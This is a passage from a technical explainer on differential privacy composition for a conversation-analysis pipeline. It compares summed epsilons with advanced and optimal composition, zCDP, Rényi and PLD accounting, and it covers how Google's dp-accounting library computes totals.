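5. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the total loss exceeds some ε′ is at most exp( t(t+1)ρ − tε′ ). The best choice of t is (ε′ − ρ)/2ρ, which gives exp( −(ε′ − ρ)²/4ρ ).
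6. Setting this probability equal to δ and solving for ε′ gives

ε′ = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)) = kε²/2 + ε√(2k ln(1/δ)).

The pipeline then satisfies (ε′, δ)-differential privacy because, in any set of outputs, those with a loss of at most ε′ are at most e^ε′ times as likely on D as on D′, and the rest have a total probability of at most δ.

The first term of the formula is the drift and the second is the spread. In the 2010 version, the drift term was kε(e^ε − 1), which is about twice as large for small epsilons. If the epsilons differ, Σε_i² replaces kε². If a provider releases k counts under a fixed total privacy loss, and one conversation can change each count by 1, adding up the epsilons requires the noise on each count to grow in proportion to k, while advanced composition requires it to grow only in proportion to √k.

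The proof also covers stages that depend on earlier outputs. The bound in step 3 holds for a later stage whatever earlier outputs it receives, so we can multiply the bounds one stage at a time. But the epsilons have to be fixed in advance.

Advanced composition therefore requires a delta above zero and many stages. It gives a smaller epsilon than the sum only when k exceeds 2 ln(1/δ)/(1 − ε/2)², which at a delta of one in a million means at least 28 stages, however small their epsilons. At a stage epsilon of 2 or more, the drift term alone is at least as large as the sum, so this version of the theorem never gives a smaller epsilon.

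The δ is less worrying here than in a mechanism that sometimes publishes a record verbatim. Every stage is pure, so the total loss never exceeds kε, even in the runs where it exceeds ε′. The provider can therefore state both the (kε, 0) and the (ε′, δ) guarantees. If some stages have deltas of their own, Steinke's general version adds them to δ, and the (kε, 0) guarantee no longer holds.

### Optimal composition

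Steps 2 and 5 both use inequalities, so advanced composition leaves some slack. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, found the exact answer by treating privacy as a guessing game. An observer sees the output and guesses whether the data were D or D′. The observer can make two kinds of error: guessing D′ when the truth is D, and guessing D when the truth is D′. A mechanism satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy exactly when every guessing rule obeys

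(first error) + e^ε × (second error) ≥ 1 − δ,

and the same inequality with the two errors swapped. The pairs of error rates that an observer can achieve form a region, and a more revealing mechanism has a larger region. A theorem that Blackwell proved in 1953 says that if one mechanism's region contains another's, then randomly processing the output of the first can reproduce the second. The region of randomised response is everything that ε allows, which proves that it is the worst case. Murtagh and Vadhan (2015), in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy*, later proved the same result without geometry.

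It is then enough to study k randomised responses. Suppose i of the k reports are untruthful. The loss is (k − 2i)ε, and there are C(k, i) ways to choose the untruthful reports, where C(k, i) is the binomial coefficient. Summing over all the cases whose loss exceeds ε′ gives the smallest valid delta:

δ(ε′) = (1 + e^ε)^(−k) × Σ C(k, i) × ( e^((k−i)ε) − e^ε′ × e^(iε) ), over all i with (k − 2i)ε > ε′.

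Each term is the probability of i untruthful reports on D, minus e^ε′ times the corresponding probability on D′. For four stages with an epsilon of 0.25 each and an ε′ of 0.5, only i = 0 contributes, and δ is (e − e^0.5)/(1 + e^0.25)^4, or 3.9%. No provider would accept a delta that large to halve the pipeline's total epsilon.

The formula is exact, so any tighter bound must use more information than the epsilons. The formula also holds when an adversary chooses each mechanism after seeing earlier outputs. At each stage, the worst case is the same randomised response whatever the earlier outputs were, so choosing adaptively does not increase the worst-case privacy loss.

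Kairouz and colleagues also derive a closed form that is easier to use:

ε′ = k × ε × tanh(ε/2) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ)).

This formula is advanced composition with the exact average loss of randomised response as the drift. Because tanh never reaches 1, the drift is always below the sum kε, so with enough stages the formula can improve on the sum even when the epsilons are large. A variant replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(e + ε√k/δ), which is smaller when ε√k is well below 1. If neither expression is below kε, the sum applies.

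The closed form is an upper bound on the optimum. For forty stages at 0.25 and a delta of one in a million, it gives 9.55, while the exact binomial formula gives 7.76. Part of the gap exists because the closed form counts the full probability of every output whose loss Z exceeds ε′ toward delta. The exact formula counts only a fraction of that probability, 1 − e^(ε′−Z), which is less than a tenth when the loss is 0.1 above ε′. Murtagh and Vadhan report that the optimum is typically 30–40% below the 2010 formula.

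Optimal composition needs a delta above zero, and the binomial formula needs equal epsilons.

### Stages with different epsilons

Most pipelines don't give every stage the same epsilon. Murtagh and Vadhan extend the reduction to this case. For pure stages with epsilons ε₁ to ε_k, we list every subset S of stages that could report truthfully and compute

δ(ε′) = Σ over S of max( e^(sum of ε_i in S) − e^ε′ × e^(sum of ε_i outside S), 0 ) / Π(1 + e^(ε_i)).

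Consider three stages with epsilons of 1 for clustering, 0.5 for sizes and 1.5 for keywords, which sum to 3. There are eight subsets:

| Truthful reports | Loss | Probability on D | Probability on D′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3 | 37.2% | 1.9% |
| Clustering, keywords | 2 | 22.6% | 3.1% |
| Sizes, keywords | 1 | 13.7% | 5.0% |
| Keywords | 0 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Clustering, sizes | 0 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
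| Clustering | −1 | 5.0% | 13.7% |
| Sizes | −2 | 3.1% | 22.6% |
| None | −3 | 1.9% | 37.2% |

To claim a total of 2 instead of 3, the provider would need a delta of 23.5%. At a delta of one in a million, the optimal total is 2.999997. The reduction is this small because the maximum loss occurs in more than a third of runs with three stages, and becomes rare only with many stages. A better composition theorem would help such a pipeline only if it accounted for how the stages work.

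The number of subsets doubles with each stage. Four stages have 16 and twenty have about a million, which a laptop handles easily, but a hundred stages are out of reach. With equal epsilons, all subsets of the same size have the same loss, so the binomial formula is short, but with unequal epsilons every subset may have a different loss. Murtagh and Vadhan prove that computing the optimum exactly is #P-complete, meaning that a fast algorithm for it could be used to count the solutions of any NP problem quickly. This holds even when every stage is pure and the epsilons sum to an arbitrarily small constant.

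Approximating the optimum is much easier. The problem resembles counting the ways to pack a knapsack under a weight limit, and Murtagh and Vadhan adapt a known algorithm for that. Their version runs in polynomial time and takes an error tolerance η. The epsilon it returns is never below the true optimum for the target δ, so it never understates the privacy loss. It is also at most η above the optimum for the smaller delta e^(−η/2)·δ. They built the algorithm into a tool that helps researchers divide a privacy budget among the statistics they want to publish from a sensitive dataset.

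The 20 keyword runs on disjoint clusters still count as one stage, so they add one factor to the enumeration, not 20.

### Concentrated and Rényi privacy

The inequality in step 3 of the derivation can also serve as a definition of privacy. A mechanism satisfies ρ-zCDP, short for zero-concentrated differential privacy, if the average of e^(tZ) is at most exp( t(t+1)ρ ) for every t ≥ 0 and every pair of neighbours. Bun and Steinke introduced this version in *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016). The steps above then become three separate rules:

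- A stage with pure epsilon ε satisfies zCDP with ρ = ε²/2.
- The values of ρ add across stages, including stages that depend on earlier outputs.
- A total of ρ converts to (ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), δ)-differential privacy, for any delta above zero.

An accountant that uses these rules tracks ρ instead of epsilon and converts to epsilon once, at the end. Converting each stage separately and adding the epsilons would count the square-root term k times, and the total would again grow in proportion to k.

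The accounting can also include Gaussian noise, which has no finite pure epsilon. If one unit can change the true answer by at most Δ and the noise has standard deviation σ, the worst-case privacy loss distribution is Gaussian, with mean ρ = Δ²/(2σ²) and variance 2ρ. A provider who uses Gaussian noise for clustering and Laplace noise for counts can therefore add the privacy losses from the two stages directly.

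Rényi differential privacy, a related definition, sets a separate limit for each value of t. It is usually stated in terms of an order α = t + 1, and requires that

ln( average of e^((α−1)Z) ) / (α − 1) ≤ ε̂(α).

At a fixed order α, the stages' ε̂(α) values add. zCDP is the special case in which ε̂(α) is at most αρ at every order above 1. An accountant that keeps the whole curve and picks the best order at the end can get a smaller epsilon than the zCDP bound gives, because the true curve of a pure DP stage falls below the line αρ.

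These definitions also help when an analyst chooses epsilons along the way. Rogers and colleagues had shown that the advanced composition formula can fail in that case. Feldman and Zrnic proved in 2021 that Rényi privacy has a simple filter. The provider fixes a budget for ρ before the first stage, adds ε²/2 to a running total for each pure stage as the analyst chooses it, and stops before the total would exceed the budget. The final conversion uses the budget, not the actual total. *f-Differential Privacy Filters*, discussed below, calls this kind of accounting the current state of the art for such interactions.

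The value ε²/2 is an upper bound on ρ. Harrison and Manurangsi (2025) list the smallest valid ρ for several mechanisms in *Exact zCDP Characterizations for Fundamental Differentially Private Mechanisms*. For an arbitrary pure stage it is ε × tanh(ε/2), the average loss of randomised response, a result they credit to later work by Steinke. For Laplace noise it is ε + e^(−ε) − 1. In most of their cases the smallest ρ equals the average loss, so a mechanism with low average loss also composes well in those cases.

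Knowing how a stage works can matter more than these refinements. In the keyword stage, one conversation changes up to five counts by 1 each, and each count has Laplace noise of scale 5/ε. The stage's epsilon is ε, so the general rule gives ρ = ε²/2. But each count has a loss of at most ε/5, so treating the five counts as five small stages gives ρ = 5 × (ε/5)²/2 = ε²/10, which is five times smaller for the same mechanism and noise. To use the smaller value, the ledger needs to record how the stage adds noise as well as its epsilon.

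### The exponential mechanism

The loss of an exponential mechanism has two parts, which is why the mechanism's exponent contains a factor of 2. The change in the chosen option's score contributes between −ε/2 and ε/2. The change in the total that turns scores into probabilities contributes an amount that is the same whichever option is chosen. On a given pair of neighbours, the loss therefore lies in an interval of width ε, such as −ε/2 to ε/2 or −0.1ε to 0.9ε, whereas the loss of a general pure mechanism can range from −ε to ε. Dong and colleagues call a mechanism whose loss always lies in an interval of width ε ε-bounded-range, following earlier work by Durfee and Rogers.

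The narrower interval reduces ρ by a factor of four. For an interval of width w, the last term in Hoeffding's lemma is t²w²/8. A general pure stage has w = 2ε, which gives ρ = ε²/2. With w = ε, the same steps give ρ = ε²/8, a bound that Harrison and Manurangsi credit to Cesar and Rogers. For a fixed total ρ, a pipeline can therefore run four times as many exponential mechanisms as arbitrary pure stages with the same epsilon. For forty exponential mechanisms with an epsilon of 0.25 each, this bound gives a total epsilon of 4.47 at a delta of one in a million, while the general bound gives 9.56.

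The result helps with text generation from clipped scores, where a single answer can take hundreds of exponential mechanisms, one for each token. It applies only if the stage is an exponential mechanism or has been proved to have bounded range. A stage known only to satisfy pure ε-differential privacy can have a range of up to 2ε.

Dong and colleagues show that the exponential mechanism does not need the 2 in its exponent when adding a record can raise scores but never lower them, as with keyword counts under the add-or-remove relation. In a choice between a keyword with 30 mentions and one with 28, removing the 2 raises the probability of selecting the more common keyword from 73% to 88% at ε = 1. The range is still ε, so ρ is still ε²/8.

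Dong and colleagues compute the optimal composition of bounded-range mechanisms. The worst case is a lopsided randomised response whose loss is either t or t − ε, for some t between 0 and ε. A larger t makes the positive loss larger but less likely. If the mechanisms are all chosen in advance, the worst case uses the same t for every stage, and it is enough to check k values of t. Computing the optimum then takes a number of operations proportional to k². In their comparison, optimal composition allows about four times as many queries for bounded-range mechanisms as for general pure mechanisms with the same budget.

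An adversary who chooses each mechanism after seeing earlier results can cause more privacy loss than one who fixes them all in advance, because the best t depends on where the random walk is. After several steps down, only large steps can still carry the walk past ε′, so a larger t is better despite its lower probability. After several steps up, smaller and likelier steps are better. Dong and colleagues prove that this gap exists whenever k is at least 4 and ε′ lies between 0 and (k − 3)ε. It closes when ε′ reaches (k − 1)ε, close to the plain sum. They knew of no earlier proof of such a gap for mechanisms with fixed privacy parameters.

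Nobody has a practical way to compute the exact adaptive optimum for more than a few stages. Dong and colleagues express it as a recursion in which every step searches over all values of t. They believe the gap is small, and their numerical checks for moderate k support this, but they have no strong upper bound on it. For practical use they prove a simpler formula that holds against an adaptive adversary:

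ε′ = Σ( ε_i/(e^(ε_i) − 1) + ln((e^(ε_i) − 1)/ε_i) − 1 ) + √( ½ ln(1/δ) Σε_i² ).

The square-root term is half the one in advanced composition. Each bracketed expression is the largest average loss a bounded-range stage can have, and Harrison and Manurangsi later proved that this expression is also the exact ρ for the worst such stage.

A dashboard that publishes the same set of rankings every month can use the non-adaptive optimum, but a service that lets analysts ask follow-up questions cannot. Private text generation cannot use it either, because the scores for each token depend on the tokens before it.

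### Privacy loss distributions

All the formulas above reduce a stage to one or two numbers. A numerical accountant can instead keep the full privacy loss distribution (PLD), which gives the probability of each possible loss when the data are D. For a worst-case pure stage, the loss is ε with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and −ε otherwise.

When stages run on the same data, their losses add, and the distribution of a sum of independent quantities is the convolution of their distributions. To convolve two distributions, we take every pair of losses, add the losses and multiply the probabilities. The table of three stages above is the convolution of three two-point distributions. From the result, the accountant computes

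δ(ε′) = average of max( 0, 1 − e^(ε′ − Z) ),

which is exact for that pair of output distributions. With k identical two-point distributions, the convolution is a binomial distribution and the calculation reproduces optimal composition. With unequal epsilons, software can round the losses up to a regular grid, so that many subsets share a grid point and their number no longer matters.

A mechanism has many pairs of neighbouring datasets, and the accountant needs one distribution that covers them all. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Ganev, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) explains the usual solution, a dominating pair, which is a pair of output distributions whose delta at every epsilon is at least as large as that of any neighbouring datasets. If each stage has a dominating pair, combining the pairs gives a dominating pair for the whole pipeline. This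 works even if later stages depend on earlier outputs, provided their privacy parameters are fixed.

The Laplace mechanism shows why a composition bound can be tighter when it uses the full distribution of the privacy loss instead of only the maximum. Suppose a count is 1 higher on D than on D′, and the noise has scale 1/ε. If the noisy count is at or above D's true value, the loss is ε. If it is at or below D′'s true value, the loss is −ε. Between the two true values, the loss rises steadily from −ε to ε. On D, the loss equals ε with probability one half, whereas randomised response at an epsilon of 1 reaches its maximum loss 73% of the time. At the same ε, the Laplace mechanism has the same maximum loss but reaches it less often, so its total loss over many stages is smaller.

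| Stage with an epsilon of 1 | Average loss in the worst case | Delta needed to claim an epsilon of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any pure mechanism | 0.462 | 28.8% |
| Laplace noise | 0.368 | 22.1% |
| Exponential mechanism | 0.123 | 7.7% |

The advantage of Laplace noise shrinks as epsilon falls. At 0.25 its average loss is only 7% below the worst case, because both averages approach ε²/2. The advantage can disappear with the discrete version of the Laplace distribution, which many systems use to add whole-number noise to counts. If one conversation changes the count by 1, no whole number lies between the two true values, so the loss is always ε or −ε. Harrison and Manurangsi note that this mechanism has the same loss distribution as randomised response, and Kairouz and colleagues had already proved that randomised response reaches the worst case under composition. A provider who publishes group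 sizes with whole-number noise therefore gains nothing by telling the accountant which mechanism it used, although it would gain something with continuous noise.

Some theorems use only slightly more information than epsilon. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a result by Ghazi and colleagues for stages that also have a known limit on total variation, the largest difference between an event's probabilities on D and D′. This limit gives a tighter total than optimal composition whenever it is stricter than the limit epsilon implies. At an epsilon of 1, for example, total variation is at most 39% for Laplace noise, compared with 46% for randomised response.

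For the exponential mechanism, Ganev and colleagues derive a single distribution that dominates every ε-bounded-range mechanism. Its density is proportional to e^(x/2) for losses x between −ε and ε. It covers all the lopsided randomised responses at once, so an accountant can convolve it with the distributions of Laplace and Gaussian stages without searching over t. They also give the delta of a single stage in closed form, for ε′ between −ε and ε:

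δ(ε′) = ( e^(ε/2) − e^(ε′/2) )² / ( e^ε − 1 ).

Unlike summing epsilons, composing full privacy loss distributions requires a delta above zero, knowledge of each mechanism, and privacy parameters fixed before the pipeline starts. Regehr and colleagues showed that fixing the parameters in advance matters even for pure stages. An analyst who picks later epsilons in response to earlier outputs needs a simpler measure, such as the ρ budget or Gaussian differential privacy (μ-GDP). μ-GDP requires that telling D from D′ be at least as hard as telling whether a single number came from a Gaussian with variance 1 centred at 0 or at μ. Stages with parameters μ₁ to μ_k combine to √(μ₁² + … + μ_k²), even when the analyst chooses each μ along the way.

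Ganev and colleagues prove that an exponential mechanism satisfies μ-GDP with

μ = −2Φ⁻¹( 1/(e^(ε/2) + 1) ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution. At an epsilon of 1, μ is 0.62. This is not always better than zCDP. It gives a smaller total when Gaussian stages use most of the budget, because μ describes Gaussian noise exactly and zCDP does not. That is the situation in AIM, a synthetic data algorithm that repeatedly uses an exponential mechanism to choose which statistic to measure and then measures it with Gaussian noise. For a pipeline made up mostly of exponential mechanisms, the ρ budget can give the smaller total.

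Both measures still discard information. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) attributes the slack in Rényi accounting to reducing a loss distribution to averages, and finds that adaptivity itself is not a fundamental barrier. The paper proves a central limit theorem for losses whose parameters depend on earlier outputs. The theorem gives strictly tighter guarantees than Rényi filters when each stage reads a very small or very large random share of the records, but these guarantees are exact only in the limit of many stages.

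## Calculations comparing the sum with the tighter bounds

A tighter theorem is worth using only if it gives a noticeably smaller total than the sum. To see when it does, we fix the sum of the stage epsilons at 1 and delta at one in a million, and vary the number of stages. The stages split the epsilon equally, so four stages get 0.25 each and ten get 0.1. Every stage satisfies pure differential privacy and reads the same conversations.

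### Equal stages that sum to 1

For four stages at 0.25, the optimal composition formula has a single term whenever the claimed total, ε′, lies between 0.5 and 1. At a delta of one in a million it becomes

10^−6 = (e − e^ε′) / (1 + e^0.25)^4.

The denominator is 27.21, which gives e^ε′ = 2.7182818 − 0.0000272 and ε′ = 0.99999. Giving up a pure guarantee therefore lowers the provider's bound on privacy loss by only 0.00001.

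The saving is tiny because all four worst-case randomised responses are truthful in 10% of runs, and a delta of one in a million can excuse almost none of that 10%. If p is the probability that all k reports are truthful, then

saving = −ln(1 − δ/p), where p = ( e^ε / (1 + e^ε) )^k,

as long as the result is below 2ε. For ten stages at 0.1, p is 0.16%, so the saving is 0.0006 and the total is 0.9994.

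With twenty stages at 0.05, p falls to 1.56 in a million, close to delta, and the shortcut no longer applies because a second outcome matters. Either all the reports are truthful, with a loss of 1, or exactly one of the twenty is untruthful, with a loss of 0.9. The denominator (1 + e^0.05)^20 is about 1,739,600, and multiplying it by delta gives

1.7396 = (e − e^ε′) + 20 × (e^0.95 − e^0.05 × e^ε′) = 54.4325 − 22.0254 × e^ε′.

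Therefore e^ε′ = 2.3924 and ε′ = 0.87. This is above 0.8, the next possible loss, so we were right to leave out the other outcomes. If the provider keeps the total at 1 and uses the tighter bound to improve accuracy, the Laplace noise on each count can shrink from scale 20 to about 17.6.

That saving depends heavily on delta. For the same twenty stages, the optimal total is 0.78 at a delta of 10^−5 but 0.9994 at 10^−9. A provider with a billion conversations needs a very small delta, so the tighter bound saves it almost nothing over twenty stages.

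For one hundred stages at 0.01, the closed form of Kairouz and colleagues already beats the sum:

100 × 0.01 × tanh(0.005) + 0.01 × √(200 × ln(10^6)) = 0.005 + 0.526 = 0.53.

Their variant with ln(e + ε√k/δ) gives 0.485, and the exact binomial formula gives 0.39. Murtagh and Vadhan report that the optimum is typically about 20% below the closed form. In this example, the exact value is 26% below the ln(1/δ) version and 19% below the variant.

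| Stages | Epsilon of each | Sum | Optimal composition | Closed form with ln(1/δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.99999 | 2.75 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9994 | 1.71 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.87 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.53 |

The last column shows the formula's value before capping it at the sum. An accountant that skips the cap would report 2.75 for a pipeline whose privacy loss is at most 1.

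### How many stages the closed form needs

The closed form beats the sum when

k × ε × tanh(ε/2) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) < kε.

Dividing by ε√k and collecting the terms in k gives √(2 ln(1/δ)) < √k × (1 − tanh(ε/2)), and therefore

k > 2 ln(1/δ) / (1 − tanh(ε/2))².

For tiny epsilons the denominator is close to 1, so the minimum at a delta of 10^−6 is 28 stages, the same as for advanced composition. The minimum is 14 at a delta of 10^−3 and 42 at 10^−9. If the epsilons must sum to 1 and delta is 10^−6, the closed form first gives a smaller bound than the sum at 29 stages, because each epsilon is then about 0.034 and the denominator is slightly below 1. The variant formula first does so at 26.

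Because 1 − tanh(ε/2) equals 2/(e^ε + 1), the threshold grows roughly as e^(2ε) for large ε. The exact optimum is always at least slightly below the sum, so it has no such threshold. Its saving becomes substantial, at least 2ε, once p drops below δ, which happens when k exceeds ln(1/δ)/ln(1 + e^−ε).

| Epsilon of each stage | Stages before the exact optimum saves at least 2ε by this test | Stages before the closed form beats the sum |
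|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 20 | 28 |
| 0.25 | 24 | 37 |
| 1 | 45 | 96 |
| 2 | 109 | 487 |
| 3 | 285 | 3,072 |
| 5 | 2,058 | about 154,000 |

All these counts assume a delta of one in a million. Most language model pipelines with a fixed design have far fewer than 20 stages that read the same data, so neither formula helps them.

### Converting a few stages to zCDP

An accountant built for Gaussian noise may convert every pure stage to zCDP as a matter of course. For four stages at 0.25, the standard rules in Steinke's chapter give

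ρ = 4 × 0.25²/2 = 0.125,

ε′ = 0.125 + 2√(0.125 × 13.816) = 0.125 + 2.628 = 2.75.

The result is nearly three times the sum, and a better conversion can't bring it down to the sum. Replacing ε²/2 with the exact value, ε × tanh(ε/2), only lowers the result to 2.746. *Optimal Conversion from Zero-Concentrated to Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Chen, Pandey and Awan, 2026) mentions a sharper conversion from ρ to epsilon and delta, by Canonne, Kamath and Steinke, which gives 2.42. No conversion from ρ alone can go below 2.25, because a count with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 2 also has a ρ of 0.125, and its true epsilon at this delta is 2.25.

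The conversion drops the hard maximum on each stage's loss. *Tight RDP & zCDP Bounds from Pure DP* (Steinke, 2024) compares the Rényi curve of a pure stage with the straight line that zCDP uses as an upper bound. The line is accurate at low orders, but at high orders it keeps rising while the true curve levels off at epsilon. For our four stages at order 11, the line is at 1.375 and the true curve is at 0.77.

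An accountant that keeps the whole Rényi curve does better if it tries high enough orders. The basic Rényi conversion adds ln(1/δ)/(α − 1) to the curve at order α. With orders up to 64, the accountant gives 1.18 for the four stages, and the result approaches 1 as the order grows.

Gaussian differential privacy doesn't improve on the sum here either. A stage with an epsilon of 0.25 has a μ of 0.313, and four of them combine to a μ of 0.626, which gives an epsilon of 2.89. Chen and colleagues prove that converting each stage from ρ to μ before composing always gives a smaller μ than adding the ρ values first, but for these four stages the difference is small (0.626 against 0.629). Their conversion is the best possible, with randomised response as the worst case, so the poor result comes from summarising each stage by μ.

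In a mixed pipeline, the accountant can avoid the problem by recording both the epsilon and the ρ of each pure stage. If every stage is pure, it reports the sum of the epsilons whenever that is smaller than the bound computed from ρ. If only one stage uses Gaussian noise, the accountant can convert that stage's ρ alone to an epsilon and add the pure epsilons to it.

### A hundred large losses

The opposite case is a service that uses a new epsilon for every answer it gives from a private collection of documents. Zhang calculates the total privacy loss for 100 responses, each satisfying pure differential privacy, at a delta of one in a million.

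| Epsilon per response | Sum | Optimal total | Chance that all 100 worst-case reports are truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 83.5 | 2.5 × 10^−14 |
| 2 | 200 | 199.6 | 3.1 × 10^−6 |
| 3 | 300 | 299.9999 | 0.8% |

The last column explains Zhang's figures. At an epsilon of 2, a report is truthful 88% of the time, and the probability of 100 truthful reports in a row is about three times delta. The shortcut formula then gives a saving of −ln(1 − 1/3.07) = 0.39. At an epsilon of 3 the saving is 0.00013, and it keeps shrinking as epsilon grows. A noticeable saving therefore requires a fairly small epsilon at each stage as well as many stages.

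Even at an epsilon of 1, the saving has little practical value. The closed form gives 98.8, barely below the sum, because at this epsilon it only improves on the sum from 96 stages onward. The optimal total of 83.5 is much lower but still allows a likelihood ratio of about 10^36. A provider here needs fewer charges against each document or a smaller epsilon per answer. Zhang also notes that the 2010 version of advanced composition stops helping once epsilon reaches ln 2 (about 0.69), because its drift term alone then equals the sum.

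Composition can seem to give a lower total when each response has its own delta. For 100 responses, each with an epsilon of 2 and a delta of 10^−4, Zhang finds an optimal total epsilon of about 192 instead of 200, at an overall delta of 0.01. The total is lower because 100 independent failures with probability 10^−4 occur at least once with probability 0.00995, and optimal composition uses the remaining 0.00005 of the overall delta to exclude rare large losses. At an epsilon of 10 per response, the same 0.00005 lowers the total of 1,000 by less than 0.0001.

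### One large stage among many small ones

Real pipelines rarely divide epsilon equally. Suppose clustering has an epsilon of 0.5 and twenty counts have 0.025 each, for a sum of 1 over 21 stages. The general formula for unequal epsilons would sum over about two million subsets of the stages. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* gives an exact method for two groups of pure stages that tracks only how many reports in each group are untruthful, which here means 42 combinations.

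The exact total is 0.90 at a delta of one in a million. Most of the saving comes from the twenty small stages. Clustering reaches its maximum loss in 62% of runs, which is too often for such a small delta to exclude.

A simpler calculation gives nearly as tight a bound. We apply optimal composition to the twenty counts alone, which lowers their total from 0.5 to 0.41, then add the full clustering epsilon to get 0.91. This is valid because basic composition lets us add an approximate guarantee to a pure one. In a pipeline where a few stages have large epsilons and many have small ones, the provider can sum the large epsilons and use optimal composition only for the stages with small ones.

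### Where each method applies

| Regime | Example | Sum | Optimal total at a delta of 10^−6 | Sensible accountant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few stages | 4 at 0.25 | 1 | 0.99999 | The sum, with delta at zero |
| Many small stages | 100 at 0.01 | 1 | 0.39 | Optimal composition or a numerical accountant |
| Many large stages | 100 at 3 | 300 | 299.9999 | The sum, though the design needs changing |

Pipelines between these regimes need their own calculation. Twenty stages at 0.05 save 13%, which may or may not justify a delta above zero.

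### What a known mechanism changes

The optimal totals are for the worst mechanism with the stated epsilons, and the total for a known mechanism can be lower. The table below shows how large the difference can be. It converts the exact ρ values of Harrison and Manurangsi to epsilon for 100 stages, each with an epsilon of 1, at the same delta.

| Mechanism in every stage | ρ per stage | Total epsilon |
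|---|---|---|
| Any pure mechanism | 0.462 | 96.7 (83.5 by optimal composition) |
| Laplace noise | 0.368 | 81.9 |
| Randomised response with five options | 0.256 | 63.2 |
| RAPPOR | 0.245 | 61.3 |
| Exponential mechanism | 0.123 | 38.4 |

RAPPOR is a method from Google for collecting statistics from users' browsers. It represents a person's answer as a row of bits with a single 1 and randomly flips each bit. Changing the answer changes two bits, each protected at ε/2, and these two losses compose better than a single loss of ε. All the totals in the table use the standard zCDP conversion, which isn't tight, so the true values are lower.

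Knowing the mechanism can help even with four stages. If all four are exponential mechanisms with epsilon 0.25, a loss near the top of the allowed range is rare. Under the worst-case distributions of Dong and colleagues, the total at this delta is largest when each stage has a maximum loss of about 0.231, which it reaches with probability 8.5%. All four reach it in about one run in 19,000. Their losses then sum to 0.924, and allowing for delta reduces this by 0.019 to 0.905, compared with 0.99999 for arbitrary pure stages. Choosing each mechanism after seeing earlier outputs does not raise this figure, because the total is at most 0.75 in any run where a stage's loss is below its maximum.

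With four Laplace stages, the tighter bound gives a total of 0.99998, almost no improvement on the sum. This is because all four losses reach their maximum together in one run out of 16, far too often for a delta of one in a million to exclude.

The tighter bound applies only if the mechanism is exactly the one in the proof. A common way to pick the best keyword is to add noise to every score and report the keyword with the highest result. Rogers and Steinke (2021), in *A Better Privacy Analysis of the Exponential Mechanism*, explain that this procedure is identical to the exponential mechanism when the noise is drawn from the Gumbel distribution, which is skewed. With Laplace or exponential noise, it does not have the same bounded-range guarantee.

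## What open-source accounting libraries compute for pure epsilon

Engineers usually describe each stage to a library, which returns one total epsilon. That total depends on how much of the description the library uses. Some libraries add the stages' epsilons, others compute the optimal total, and a few settings return more than the sum.

### Google's dp-accounting

Google's Python package dp-accounting covers many kinds of mechanism, and other tools build on it. A user describes each stage as an event, which holds the mechanism's parameters but no data. *DpEvent* lists 21 event types. A Laplace event holds the ratio of the noise scale to the most one record can contribute, so a ratio of 4 means an epsilon of 0.25. An epsilon-delta event holds only those two numbers, for a stage whose inner workings the user doesn't know. Google recommends a more specific event wherever one exists, because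 a single epsilon and delta rarely capture a mechanism's whole privacy loss.

An accountant object combines the events. Its `compose` method adds an event, `get_epsilon` returns the total epsilon for a chosen delta, `get_delta` returns the delta for a chosen epsilon, and `ledger` returns everything composed so far. The interface in dp-accounting's *Privacy Accountant* has no budget ceiling, so a provider that wants to stop at an epsilon of 1 has to write that check itself.

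The package also has no general event for stages that read disjoint data. If the provider composes one event for each of its 20 keyword runs, the accountant treats them as 20 stages on the same conversations. To avoid this, the provider has to establish that the clusters are disjoint and then log a single event.

The first of the package's two accountants convolves privacy loss distributions. Google's *Source code for dp_accounting.pld.pld_privacy_accountant* (2021), in the copy online in July 2026, shows how that accountant handles the three events that matter most in a pure differential privacy pipeline.

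For an event described only by its epsilon and a delta of zero, the privacy loss distribution accountant uses the distribution of randomised response. The total is therefore optimal apart from rounding, even when the epsilons are unequal. Google's *privacy loss distribution* (2020), an older copy of the file that builds these distributions, contains the formula.

For a Laplace event, the accountant uses the Laplace mechanism's own distribution, which reaches the maximum loss less often.

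For an exponential-mechanism event, it again uses the worst-case distribution, as if the user had logged only an epsilon. Google's programmers call this a "(loose) upper bound" in a comment. The total is safe but higher than necessary, because the calculation leaves out the mechanism's narrower range of losses. For four exponential mechanisms with epsilon 0.25 each, it computes a total epsilon of 0.99999 at a delta of one in a million, although the worst case for such mechanisms is 0.905. The dominating distribution that Ganev and colleagues derived would give about 0.91.

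### Rounding and neighbouring relations

The accountant places every loss on a grid, with a default step of 0.0001, so that it can convolve distributions quickly. *Connect the Dots* (2022) gives methods for both pessimistic estimates, which overstate delta at every epsilon, and optimistic estimates, which understate it. Only a pessimistic estimate gives a valid guarantee. Google's 2020 code rounds each loss up by default.

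An epsilon of 0.25 is exactly 2,500 steps of 0.0001, so the four-stage pipeline has no rounding error. An epsilon of one third is rounded up to 0.3334, so the 2020 code gives 1.0002 for three such stages, when the true sum is 1. With a bare event, the error is at most 0.0001 per stage. The total hardly matters for a short pipeline but could reach 0.1 over a thousand stages.

The accountant's neighbouring relation is add-or-remove-one by default. The user can instead choose replace-one or replace-special, which swaps a record for a designated blank one, but cannot change the relation later. The PLD accountant rejects a Laplace event under replace-one because replacing a record can change the sum by twice the amount the event assumes. The event's epsilon would then be half the true one. Randomised response needs one of the replacement relations, since a missing respondent sends no report.

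The software can't check bare events this way because it can't determine which neighboring relation their epsilon is based on. It accepts a clustering epsilon from an add-or-remove paper and a generator epsilon from a replace-one paper in the same ledger without raising an error.

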